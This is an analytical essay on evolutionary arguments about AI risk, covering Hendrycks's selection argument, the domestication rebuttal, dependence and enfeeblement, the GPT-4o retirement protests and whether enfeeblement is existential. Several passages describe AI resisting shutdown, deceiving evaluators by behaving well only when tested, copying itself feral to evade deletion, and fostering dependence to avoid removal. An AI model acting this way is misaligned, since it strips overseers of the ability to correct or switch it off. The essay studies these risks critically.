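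By their criterion, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which cover both evolution in the wild, as with wolves, and breeding by people, as with spaniels. But when he argues that selection produces selfishness, his examples are lions, cuckoos and parasites, which people don't breed. Evidence about this blind selection doesn't show what will happen when intelligent people do the selecting.

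Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In textbook cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, and nobody guides the process. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large changes on purpose, companies borrow ideas from their rivals, and people choose the results. The borrowing between companies is less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich suggest, because bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which is one way that resistance to antibiotics spreads so quickly.

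Deliberate changes are a better objection, and the Price equation shows why. In the earlier example, successors were like their predecessors, and the share of AI systems that were hard to switch off rose from 50% to 60%. Suppose instead that developers find and fix the problem in a quarter of the successors that would have had it. The share then falls to 45%. The trait still helps a system to spread, so the first term of the equation is positive, but the last term is negative and larger in size. Developers would need to fix only more than one in six of these successors to make the trait rarer.

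In his appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, which requires that variation be retained "without developmental bias". A developer who retrains every new system to accept being switched off introduces such a bias. The strict conditions are sufficient but not necessary for evolution, so a trait could still spread when they fail. But its spread would no longer be "assured given basic conditions", which is how Hendrycks describes evolution in general.

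Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He replies that even if one developer is careful, a competitor may build the more selfish system if it works better. He adds that people may come to depend on a system before they discover what is wrong with it, and by then it is too late to select against it. He also argues that training can't reliably remove deception from a system that understands how people are testing it, because the system can behave well during the test.

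Boudry and Friederich find the last reply circular. A system that hides its selfish motives from developers must already have selfish motives, and those are what natural selection was supposed to explain. A properly Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding.

The charge of circularity works against the argument about scheming AI systems, but Hendrycks also describes a kind of deception that needs no hidden motive. People train AI systems by rewarding answers they believe are right. When they are mistaken, they reward answers that repeat their mistake. Over time, this favors systems that appear useful over systems that are useful, even if the people training them mean well. A dog breeder has less of this problem because she can usually tell whether a dog bites. The problem gets worse as people lose the knowledge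 they need to check answers, so enfeeblement is a threat to domestication as well as a possible result of it.

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. A docile AI system could also leave people less capable. In a passage on how good objectives can go wrong, Hendrycks writes that AI systems designed to be highly helpful could enfeeble people while doing only what they were told. He mentions people who can barely find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps, and a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents couldn't spell "separate". Domestication is therefore a good objection to the claim that evolution will produce power-hungry AI, but it does little to rebut the claim that people will select AI systems that leave them less able to manage on their own.

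### Influence in name only

Hendrycks mainly answers the domestication model by arguing that humans have "only nominal influence" over selection, as he and his colleagues put it in the overview. A manager may be free to choose any AI system on the market, but if her firm will go bankrupt unless she chooses the most productive one, competition in effect determines her choice. Hendrycks therefore sees no use in distinguishing natural from artificial selection here, and considers nearly all industrial AI development to be natural selection.

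Whether the claim is true depends on whether safety makes an AI system less competitive. Suppose that five companies each have 20% of a market, and one of them removes a dangerous feature that customers like. If this makes its system 10% less successful than the others in each generation, its market share falls to about 8% after ten generations. The company has complete control over its own product but very little influence over what most people end up using. If customers dislike the feature, the company that removes it gains market share from its rivals instead. If a law requires all five companies to remove the feature, none of them loses market share to the others by doing so.

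Hendrycks and colleagues offer as evidence two cases in which people who cared about safety found that they needed money and had to join the competition to get it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but in 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left and founded Anthropic, which first concentrated on safety research and then became convinced that it had to sell products too.

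The two cases support the claim that competition constrains AI companies, but they are much weaker evidence about which AI systems the companies select. A firm can change its legal structure to raise money and still train its models to be honest, especially if customers will pay for honesty. Showing that influence over selection is nominal would require cases in which developers knew that a system had a dangerous trait, wanted to remove it, and released the system anyway because they expected a rival to release a similar one.

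Hendrycks's history of AI techniques comes closer. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Researchers later turned to deep learning, in which a system learns from data and even its makers don't fully understand the result. They gained much better performance but lost a good deal of transparency. This change happened across the whole field and concerns a property of the systems themselves. It is less clear that the researchers had only nominal influence. Many of them may have thought the exchange was worthwhile, since they had no transparent system that could do the same things.

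One company's behavior would not settle whether Hendrycks's argument is right. If a company withheld a finished model because it failed a safety test, this would show that people can act against their commercial interest, at least for a while. But it might not affect selection, since the fault would still spread if customers bought a rival's model that shared it. A company that abandoned a safety promise because its rivals had never made one would be behaving as Hendrycks predicts, but it might still keep selecting obedient models.

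Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become very safe, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards. In their view, the outcome depends on whether customers, regulators and courts reward safety.

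Hendrycks uses aviation to illustrate both the dangers of competition and the benefits of regulation. In the overview, he and his colleagues blame competition with Airbus for the haste behind two crashes of a new Boeing aircraft, which killed 346 people. In his own paper, he praises the regulator that approves new aircraft and reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years. These claims are compatible, because competition can tempt a manufacturer to cut corners even as the industry becomes safer overall, provided that somebody investigates the crashes and has the power to ground the planes.

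Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft and reactors. It has far more uses, so nobody can list all the ways it might fail, and engineers understand it less well. They reply that this lack of understanding is not new, since farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding heredity. Some crops went wrong, such as potatoes that occasionally turned poisonous, but farmers still chose what to plant.

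For enfeeblement, the comparison with aviation fails for a different reason. Crashes are easy to identify, and passengers avoid airlines that have too many of them, but a customer whose AI system gradually makes her less capable is likely to be pleased with it throughout. Her loss of skill may also harm other people more than it harms her, as in the economic model in which each person who stops learning adds a little less to everyone's knowledge. Consumer preferences would therefore do little to discourage such a product, and might well reward it.

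In the TIME essay, published within weeks of the overview, Hendrycks writes that "we are still in command". He can mean both this and the claim about nominal influence, despite their apparent conflict, because a single firm may have almost no say in which AI systems spread, while all firms and governments together have a great deal, if they can agree to use it.

### The dispute over evolving AI

In a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do neither. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, welcomes the distinction, which closely matches his own between domesticated and feral AI, but disagrees about how near ecosystem scenarios are.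 In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he also calls it strange that writers on AI risk pay so little attention to evolution, a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

Tierra is an artificial ecosystem in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Without human direction, they have evolved parasites, parasites that live off those parasites, and various forms of deception. Tierra runs in isolation, so its programs do not affect anything outside it, but it shows that selfish behavior can evolve in software as well as in animals.

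Müller and colleagues think that some current AI techniques are "edging closer" to such an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that improve themselves. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Boudry replies that people chose the two tests, which cover bug fixing and a range of coding challenges, and that success on them largely determines which agents have successors. On this evidence, he seems right to call this process breeding. But an agent that writes its own successor takes over part of the breeder's job, and people could later let agents write the tests too.

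The biologists' central objection to the domestication model is that people have mostly bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect how easy they are to control, such as coat colour or the size of a corn cob, whereas they select AI for intelligence and depend on being more intelligent than it to keep control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

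Chess programs are a weak example here. In their paper, Boudry and Friederich themselves describe such a program as having a narrow goal and no idea of what it is or how people trained it. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their own situation. A chess program can keep improving at chess without learning that it has an off switch, but a system that manages a company's computers will probably have to learn where the switches are. Learning this doesn't give a system the goal of avoiding shutdown, but it would make a system that somehow acquired that goal much harder to control than a chess program.

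Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls the breeding. Some companies publish their models for anyone to copy and modify, and a user may then select for traits that the original developer tried to remove. Boudry says domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops according to their own preferences, without any central plan. He adds that many breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on one selfish type. This is a good point about aggression, which few customers want, but it is less reassuring about traits that nearly all customers want, such as convenience.

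He treats harmful selection by users the same way. He argues that if people breed AI systems to be addictive, those people are to blame, as tobacco companies were for designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. Hendrycks uses a similar example, social media algorithms that spread because they hold people's attention, and calls the process natural selection. The two men agree about the harm and the commercial pressure behind it, so much of their remaining disagreement is over what to call the process.

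They differ more over deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already show some skill at it. Boudry thinks that current models produce deceptive text mostly because they continue whatever story they are given, and human stories are full of liars. He also cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better-behaved models, as rising scores on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend) suggest. But an AI system playing a villain can still do real damage if it has access to bank accounts. The test scores are also ambiguous, because models selected for high scores may not behave well when nobody is testing them.

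If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, both sides think they would be hard to eradicate. Each attempt to delete them would spare the ones that were best at escaping, just as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. Boudry expects such copying to begin at some point, by accident or design, but he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses and security software have been in an arms race for decades, and neither has won for good. He relies on obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. That might well work, but people would then depend on AI for one more important job.

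## Dependence on AIs as a trait that selection rewards

When someone hands a task to an AI system, the people who used to do it get less practice, and the system's developer gains a user and therefore a reason to make more systems like it. The same decisions thus cause people to lose skills and AI to spread, and each effect can speed up the other. Users keep a system longer if they would struggle to give it up, so such systems become more common. As they do, fewer people keep the skills they would need to do without them.

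Hendrycks compares two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that people keep because it is so much a part of daily operations. He suggests that a system could protect itself by making its operators rely on it for their "wellbeing, success, or basic needs". Dependence can also arise without any planning by the system. A payroll system that has handled ten years of special cases is hard to remove because nobody in the office remembers them.

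Loss of skill also affects the people who choose between systems. In one of Hendrycks's fictional scenarios, overseers check the work of AI agents carefully at first but stop after months or years without finding anything to correct. Ending the checks saves money, but the checks also kept up the overseers' knowledge of the job. If a later version is worse, they may not notice. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect people to hand over some of the choosing by putting AI systems in charge of developing other AI systems.

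But only some kinds of dependence give an AI system an advantage over its rivals. A bookkeeper who has forgotten how to balance accounts needs an AI system, but she can use any competent one. Her lost skill helps AI systems compete with human bookkeepers but not with each other. A firm whose records only one system can read is stuck with that system, even if its bookkeepers are excellent. An AI company therefore has a good reason to tie customers to its own product but little reason to make them less skilled. If selection among AI systems produces enfeeblement, it probably does so as a side effect.

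### Systems that people cannot easily give up

Several of the selfish traits that Hendrycks and colleagues list would make AI systems hard to do without. One is a tendency to help build companies or infrastructure so complicated that only AI can operate them. A crew trained on a power grid that AI has since redesigned, for example, could keep all its old skills and still be unable to take over.

AI systems may also become part of power grids or the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people may then reject an easy off-switch because it would make the service less reliable. This concern is reasonable, since a technician could press an emergency switch by mistake, or a saboteur could press it on purpose. A careful grid operator might therefore make its AI system hard to switch off, even if the system had done nothing to encourage that decision.

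Affection makes AI companions hard to replace. Besides the chatbot that says "ouch!", Hendrycks and colleagues mention systems that are charming or funny, or that imitate dead relatives. A widow who talks every evening to an imitation of her husband will not switch to a rival product because it has better reviews. Companionship therefore ties her very effectively to one particular system, though she may be as capable as ever of running her own life.

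### An illustration with invented numbers

A small difference in how easily customers can leave is enough to change a market. Suppose that two versions of an AI product are equally good and attract new customers at the same rate, equal to 40% of their existing customers in each generation. The ordinary version loses 30% of its existing customers per generation, so its use multiplies by 1.1. The other version creates dependence and loses only 10%, so its use multiplies by 1.3. If the version that creates dependence starts with 10% of the market, its share after n generations is

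share = (0.1 × 1.3ⁿ) / (0.1 × 1.3ⁿ + 0.9 × 1.1ⁿ)

This reaches about 37% after ten generations and passes 50% at the fourteenth. The company that makes the ordinary version might not notice a problem, since its sales have nearly quadrupled by then.

Now suppose that buyers avoid the version that creates dependence, or that a regulator taxes it. A 10% penalty of either kind lowers its multiplier from 1.3 to 1.17, and a 20% penalty lowers it to 1.04.

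| Generation | Share with no penalty | Share with a 10% penalty | Share with a 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| 10 | 37% | 17% | 6% |
| 14 | 54% | 21% | 5% |
| 20 | 76% | 28% | 3% |

The smaller penalty only delays the outcome. To stop the version from gaining ground, a penalty has to cancel its whole advantage, which here requires a penalty of about 15%. If the 20% penalty starts only at the fourteenth generation, the market takes another 42 generations to return to where it started, because the penalty outweighs the advantage only slightly.

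Enfeeblement weakens a penalty imposed by buyers, because people who can't do without a product can't boycott it. Suppose the penalty is the full 20% only when every buyer takes part, and shrinks in proportion as buyers lose the ability to do without the product. Once about 23% of them have lost it, the penalty no longer cancels the advantage of the version that creates dependence, and that version starts to spread again. More buyers then become dependent, which weakens the penalty further. A tax would not weaken in this way, but the officials who set it would have to be able to recognize dependence.

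This assumes that the advantage stays the same for many generations, which seldom happens in real markets. Some buyers also dislike being tied to a supplier and will pay extra to avoid it. The calculation shows how large an effect a steady advantage can have, but someone would have to measure whether AI products that create dependence have one.

### Why switching off could become impossible

In an appendix of common questions, Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons why people might be unable to simply shut down AI systems that became dangerous. A catastrophe might happen too quickly to respond to, an AI system might acquire a drive to preserve itself, and malicious people might control some systems. Even if people could deactivate individual systems, there is no off-switch for AI development as a whole.

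Another of their reasons is enfeeblement, though they don't use the word in this answer. Once people have lost the skills to do the work themselves, shutting the systems down could be "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible".

"Impossible" here could mean that people are unable to switch an AI system off, or that they can't live with the result if they do. If AI ran a city's waterworks, an engineer could probably still cut the power in an afternoon, but the city would then have no water and nobody who knew how to restore it, so no responsible council would give the order. The city might still replace the system with another AI system, which would be a good remedy for a fault in one product but a poor one if every product on the market had the same fault.

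Hendrycks compares the problem to the internet, which it is now too late to shut down and rebuild with better security. The comparison fits dependence but not enfeeblement. Many engineers understand the internet, and some could design a safer one, but as Hendrycks says, the obstacle is getting everyone to act together. A society could therefore lose the option of switching AI off while its experts were still competent.

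Hendrycks and colleagues also expect some people to defend AI systems on moral grounds. They mention that Saudi Arabia has granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia and that a robot named Paro has an entry in a Japanese household registry. These gestures are weak evidence, since nobody had to give anything up to make them. A better test would be a system that its owner wanted to remove and its users wanted to keep. In the same answer, they predict that AI systems could develop "a dedicated user base, or even a fanbase" that would resist attempts to restrict them, and one system did develop such a user base two years later.

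### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though software developers could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In GPT-4o's last week in ChatGPT, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in Fortune a second revolt, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

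Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work and other practical purposes. One user called GPT-4o's sudden removal a huge blow to a creative business. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also quotes a Japanese user who said the old model had felt like a friend and who had cried all morning.

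Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said that no alternative was as good. Both researchers searched for the campaign's own hashtag, so their figures show why supporters wanted GPT-4o back but not how many users agreed.

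When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This probably understates the attachment to it, since only paying users could choose it. Still, nearly everyone had switched to other models, and the protests that had saved GPT-4o in August did not prevent its retirement in February.

The GPT-4o case supports the predictions that users will defend an AI system they are fond of and that their anger can change a company's plans. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, and treats the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities. But the protest kept the model available for only six more months. OpenAI had a replacement that most customers accepted, and it could switch off GPT-4o without disrupting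 essential services such as water.

The model's successors are better evidence for selection. OpenAI said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more personality and a setting for warmth. So a trait can spread after the system that made it popular is gone. But OpenAI was also selecting in the other direction. As Wu recounts, it had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and it listed reduced unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. It seems to have wanted a model that people would like without depending on it, but the campaign doesn't show whether that is possible.

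Neither Lai nor Wu measured whether GPT-4o's users had lost any skills, so the case provides almost no evidence about enfeeblement. It concerns attachment to one model, in a market where users could switch to another the same day. To learn how much people depend on AI in general, a researcher would need to observe what they did during a month without any AI.

### The "Autonomous Economy" story, stage by stage

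Hendrycks and colleagues combine enfeeblement and selection in "Autonomous Economy", the story that closes their section on evolutionary pressures. Its stages show which parts depend on the argument about enfeeblement and which depend on the argument about selection.

| What happens in the story | Part played by enfeeblement | Part played by selfish AI |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over simple tasks such as drafting emails, then others with less supervision | None yet | None, except that AI takes over human work |
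| Firms automate whole departments, and their rivals follow | None yet | People copy the best-performing systems and may spread deception and self-preservation with them |
| Business becomes too fast for people to follow, and AI systems run the economy | None yet, though people have lost control | Not needed, since speed is enough |
| People stop learning, and AI companions replace much of their contact with each other | People lose the ability to look after and govern themselves | Not needed |
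| People cannot reverse the process, and some of them want rights for AI | The main obstacle to going back | Not needed |
| AI systems pursue their own goals, with catastrophic results | A reason why nobody can stop them | Essential |

Selfish traits appear in the story well before enfeeblement, but they make little difference until the end. Even if every AI system were honest and obedient, people would still hand the economy over to AIs because it moved too fast for them, and they would still stop learning. The story would end with a helpless population cared for by benign AI systems.

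If people instead kept their skills after AI systems took over the economy, there would be a period when millions of them still remembered how to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues pass over this period quickly, though it may be the best chance anyone has to change course. If firms handed over the economy in ten years, most of the people who used to run it would still be alive, and many would be of working age. They could not match the speed of the AI systems, so taking the economy back would mean accepting a slower and poorer one. They might well refuse to do that, but they would still be able to.

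The last step is also less certain than the story makes it seem. Hendrycks and colleagues first write that people would be almost powerless "if" the AI systems started to act in harmful ways, but in the final paragraph the systems' selfish traits "eventually lead them" to do so. Enfeeblement would make harmful behavior much harder to stop, but it isn't a reason to expect such behavior. The story's reason is the claim that selection favors selfish systems, and the comparison with domestication puts that claim in doubt.

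### Cared for or displaced

In the overview's paragraph on enfeeblement, people have what they need but no longer understand or control their civilization. The section on evolutionary pressures describes a more dramatic outcome that requires more assumptions, in which people become "a displaced, second-class species" whose interests AI systems disregard.

People could end up cared for but incapable even if AI systems wanted nothing. For example, if an obedient AI system ran a town's waterworks perfectly for sixty years, there might be no one left in the town who understood how it worked. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to making this point when they consider whether AI would need a drive for power to pose a serious risk. They answer that it would not, because people could use AI maliciously or recklessly, a system could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen or drifting goal, and people may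 cede power to AI as competition leads them to automate.

AI systems would displace people only if they also put their own spread or goals ahead of human welfare and people were unable to stop them. Enfeeblement could explain why people were unable to stop them, but so could a large gap in capability. Hendrycks and colleagues compare humanity's future position to that of gorillas today, whose survival depends on human decisions. Gorillas lost control of their future because another species became far more capable than they were, not because they lost their own skills. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise take control from people who were still excellent engineers.

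Enfeeblement therefore matters most for displacement if AI systems are only somewhat more capable than people. A society that could run its own farms and power stations might survive the months needed to shut such systems down. An enfeebled society could not, so AI would become dangerous to it at a lower level of ability.

AI systems could also displace the people in their care without any revolt. Suppose that AI systems award most contracts to other AI systems, and that the winners tend to be those that spend slightly less on feeding people. The food would get a little worse each year. People would notice and complain, but they would no longer know how to grow their own food.

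## Why the authors count enfeeblement as an existential risk

Hendrycks and colleagues call enfeeblement "an existential risk" at the end of a sentence about economic automation, but they offer very little argument for putting it in the same class as extinction. The claim needs some argument because an enfeebled society could be peaceful, well fed and fairly cheerful, and nobody in it would have to die young.

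Hendrycks reused the sentence in his textbook but left out those three words. He still makes the claim in the chapter on safety engineering, where he writes that AI could push automation so far that enfeeblement results, and that this "could represent a catastrophe from which humanity may not recover". The words "could" and "may" make this a good deal weaker than the 2023 version.

Classifying enfeeblement as an existential risk matters because Hendrycks and colleagues hold such risks to a much stricter standard than others. They want AI development to go slowly enough to keep existential risk negligible, and give less than 0.001% per century as an example. The textbook's example is 0.01%. Even under that looser limit, a 1% chance of enfeeblement this century would be a hundred times too high. They are this strict because extinction is permanent. Enfeebled people are still alive, so the same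 standard makes sense for enfeeblement only if it is about as lasting as extinction and comparably bad.

The claim therefore depends on three premises, which the authors don't set out separately: enfeeblement is very bad, it affects all of humanity, and it is permanent. Enfeeblement in a single country would not be enough, since its neighbours could still run a power grid and teach others to do so.

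### A contented population that can do very little

The overview objects that an enfeebled humanity is not flourishing and is no longer in effective control. In the 2022 appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika make the point about flourishing more philosophically, writing that such a world would be morally undesirable "according to objective list theory". This theory holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, usually including happiness, health, friendship, knowledge and achievement. Enfeebled people might have the first three, but they would have little knowledge and few achievements.

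The textbook calls this kind of view "objective goods theory" and describes two rival theories. Hendrycks applies all three to what a chatbot should do for its users, so the conclusions below are inferences from his definitions.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Likely verdict on a contented, incapable population |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pleasure than pain | Their lives are good, perhaps better than most lives today |
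| Preference satisfaction | Getting what one prefers | Good by the preferences they have, unclear by the ones they would have if fully informed |
| Objective goods | Having goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship | Their lives lack important goods, however pleasant they are |

A hedonist thinks knowledge is worth having only for the pleasure it brings. In the textbook's example, people who love literature might stop valuing it if someone proved to them that reading the classics made them less happy. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with a town whose residents no longer understand its waterworks, as long as the water is clean and the residents are content. The hedonist could object if the residents were bored or anxious, which is quite possible.

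Preference theories are harder to apply because people have several kinds of preference. If people's choices reveal what they want, a population that keeps handing tasks to AI is getting what it wants. Hendrycks warns against inferring preferences from choices in this way, since a chatbot could keep people coming back by unsavoury means, such as becoming distant after being friendly. A better guide may be what people would prefer if they understood all the options. If fully informed, most people alive today would probably want their descendants to keep some control over their own affairs.

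However, the descendants may not want it. Hendrycks discusses "transformative experiences", such as becoming a parent or converting to a religion, that change what a person prefers. It is hard to say whether to judge such a change by people's preferences before it or after it. Enfeeblement would be a similar change spread over several generations. Engineers who hand over a waterworks may hope that their grandchildren will understand it, but the grandchildren may not want to. By then the engineers will be dead, and Hendrycks leaves open whether dead people's preferences count.

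The argument that enfeeblement would keep people from flourishing rests mainly on objective list theory, which many people find condescending because it implies that someone who is perfectly happy without any interest in art has a deficient life. The textbook suggests the reply that the extra goods benefit people only if they enjoy them. This reply defends the theory, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use the theory to argue against enfeeblement, because people who don't enjoy learning would lose nothing by knowing very little.

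A stronger defense of the theory would be that people who have never learned anything difficult are poor judges of whether they would enjoy it. Most children would not choose to start the violin, but some who start anyway are later very glad they did. It follows only that some enfeebled people are missing a pleasure, not that all of them are living badly, let alone so badly that their condition should be classed with extinction.

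### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known argument against the view that only experiences matter. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that can give a person any experience she likes. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects readers to realize they would not plug in, which would mean they want something besides pleasant experiences. He suggests that they want to do things and to be a certain kind of person.

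In the textbook, Hendrycks gives a similar but cruder example, "wireheading", in which an electrode or a drug produces happiness directly and nothing else in the person's life changes. He observes that most people dislike the idea, and presents objective goods theory as one way to explain why.

These examples are evidence against hedonism, but an enfeebled person is not in a tank. At least some of her friends are real. If she plays the cello, even badly, she is really playing it, and she may know that AI systems run the waterworks. Nozick's machine repels people largely because it involves deception and isolation, and enfeeblement requires neither. Someone could consistently refuse to plug in and still be happy to live in a town whose machinery nobody understands, as many people more or less do already.

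A second device in Nozick's book, the "result machine", fits the case better. It produces in the real world whatever result a person would have brought about herself, so she deceives no one and the novel actually exists. Nozick still finds it disturbing because it would live people's lives for them, which is close to the worry in the overview. But the intuition is weaker than with the tank. Few people would mind a result machine that did their laundry, and many would be grateful for one that cured their cancer, even if they would have liked to find the cure themselves. The machine becomes troubling only when it takes over nearly everything, including decisions about what to do next.

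Relying on people's reluctance to plug in is also a problem, because it may partly be a reluctance to change. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine all her life, and could now leave it for a world she had never seen, might well choose to stay. Children in an enfeebled society would be in her position. Having grown up dependent, they would find the alternative strange and rather hard work.

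Nozick asks his readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. That is reasonable in a thought experiment about the value of pleasure, but the question is one of the main ones in an argument about enfeeblement. It leads to the other objection in the overview, that people are no longer in effective control. Even a hedonist has to care about control, because contented people who can't inspect or repair what keeps them contented have no protection if their comfort begins to fail.

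Control also matters for correcting moral mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if the ancient Greeks had built powerful AI systems, they might have given those systems values that many people now consider unethical. They conclude that AI systems should adapt as people's moral views improve. An obedient system could adapt only if someone noticed the mistake, understood which of the system's activities depended on it, and could tell whether the new instructions had worked. A society that had lost these abilities might keep its founders' mistakes for a very long time while remaining quite happy with them. This is a better reason than the lack of achievement to call enfeeblement very bad, because it doesn't depend on any one theory of wellbeing.

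### Whether people could recover

The overview's strongest statement about permanence is in a fictional story, "Autonomous Economy", where Hendrycks and colleagues write that people depend on AI so heavily that it would be "intractable" to reverse the process. But a problem can be intractable for two hundred years and then be solved. Two centuries of helplessness would be dreadful, but brief in the history of a species that is hundreds of thousands of years old. Enfeeblement is existential only if people can never recover, or are at least very unlikely to.

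People could use books, manuals and recordings to relearn lost skills, but these records leave out tacit knowledge. Hendrycks's textbook classes tacit knowledge among the "unknown knowns" and gives the example of a student who finds in an exam that she can answer a question she never prepared for but can't explain why her answer is right. An engineer with knowledge of this kind can't write it all down, because she doesn't know that she has it. Her successors would have to rediscover it by trial and error, which is slow, although humanity did once work out how to build waterworks without any records.

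Recovery would be much faster with living teachers. The imaginary country whose 1,500 water engineers dwindled to 150 could double their number every five years if each engineer trained one newcomer in that time. Leaving retirements aside, the number would pass 1,500 in about 17 years. Starting from only five engineers, it would take about 41 years. If none were left, nobody could train the first newcomers, and the country would have to rely on its records, on foreigners or on machines.

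AI systems might be excellent teachers. One with the tacit knowledge to run a waterworks might also be able to teach people how, using a simulator and repeating lessons as often as needed. People could learn while the system stayed on, so neither their dependence on it nor a campaign for AI rights would prevent them from learning. They could also test their progress without relying on the AI's assessment, by running a small part of the network by hand for a week and checking whether water came out of the taps.

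This reply makes it harder to claim that enfeeblement is permanent. If AI systems are willing to teach, people can recover whenever they choose to, and the condition lasts only because they don't. If the systems refuse to teach or teach badly on purpose, people may be trapped, but then the catastrophe comes largely from AI systems working against them, a risk the overview covers in a separate chapter on rogue AIs.

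The Center for AI Safety's best argument that enfeeblement could last is that even an obedient AI can't restore lost skills if people never ask it to teach them. Someone who spends ten years learning hydraulics gains very little if AI will always run the pumps better than she can. She benefits only if thousands of others also learn their trades, so that together they could take back some control, and she has no assurance that they will. Enfeeblement could therefore persist as a kind of value lock-in. It also matters whether AI gives people answers or lessons, as in the Turkish mathematics trial, and an enfeebled population might prefer answers.

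Still, a lack of motive to recover is a weak reason to expect enfeeblement to be permanent. Over a thousand years, a serious scare, a charismatic leader or a renewed interest in practical skills would probably lead some generation to try. To rule out recovery, the authors would need to explain why every such attempt must fail. The most plausible explanation is that AI systems would by then have rebuilt everything to designs humans couldn't understand. People would have to build a simpler system beside the existing one and accept a much lower standard of living while they did.

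Some communities might also never become dependent. The Amish already decline many technologies that their neighbours use, and similar groups could decline AI. They would provide redundancy, which the textbook illustrates with a car whose handbrake still works when the foot brake fails. If each of ten such communities had an independent 20% chance of keeping its skills for a thousand years, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

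The ten communities' fates might not be independent, since a surge in the price of farmland, or AI systems taking over the land, could ruin them all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to eliminate companies that refuse AI, but a religious community doesn't have to make a profit and can stay poor for centuries if others leave it alone. The bigger limitation is that people who live simply tend to preserve the skills of a simple life, and a village of superb farmers could not take over a national power grid. But they would still be used to running their own affairs, which would give them a good chance of working out the rest in time. That makes it much harder to call the loss both universal and permanent.

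Of the three premises, the claim that enfeeblement would be permanent has the least support. It is plausible mainly if another condition also holds, such as AI systems resisting human attempts to regain control, technology being too complex for any human to master, or a disaster striking before people have had time to relearn lost skills.

### Enfeeblement as a weakness in other disasters

That last possibility suggests another way enfeeblement could be existential. So far it has been treated as an end state, the condition in which humanity remains. It could also be a temporary weakness that leaves humanity unable to survive a disaster it would otherwise have survived. Enfeeblement then need not be permanent, since twenty years of helplessness would be enough if the disaster came during that time. It need not be bad in itself either, so a hedonist could accept the argument.

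In the 2022 risk formula, the ability to cope (C) divides everything else. If the hazard, exposure and vulnerability stay the same while C falls by half, the risk doubles:

(Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability) / (C/2) = 2 × (Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability) / C

Halving a civilization's ability to cope a second time makes the risk four times its original level. The textbook adds up the risks from separate hazards, so a general loss of know-how would raise the whole total, including the risk from floods and epidemics. The doubling is only hypothetical, since nobody has measured a civilization's ability to cope, and it is not obvious what unit to use.

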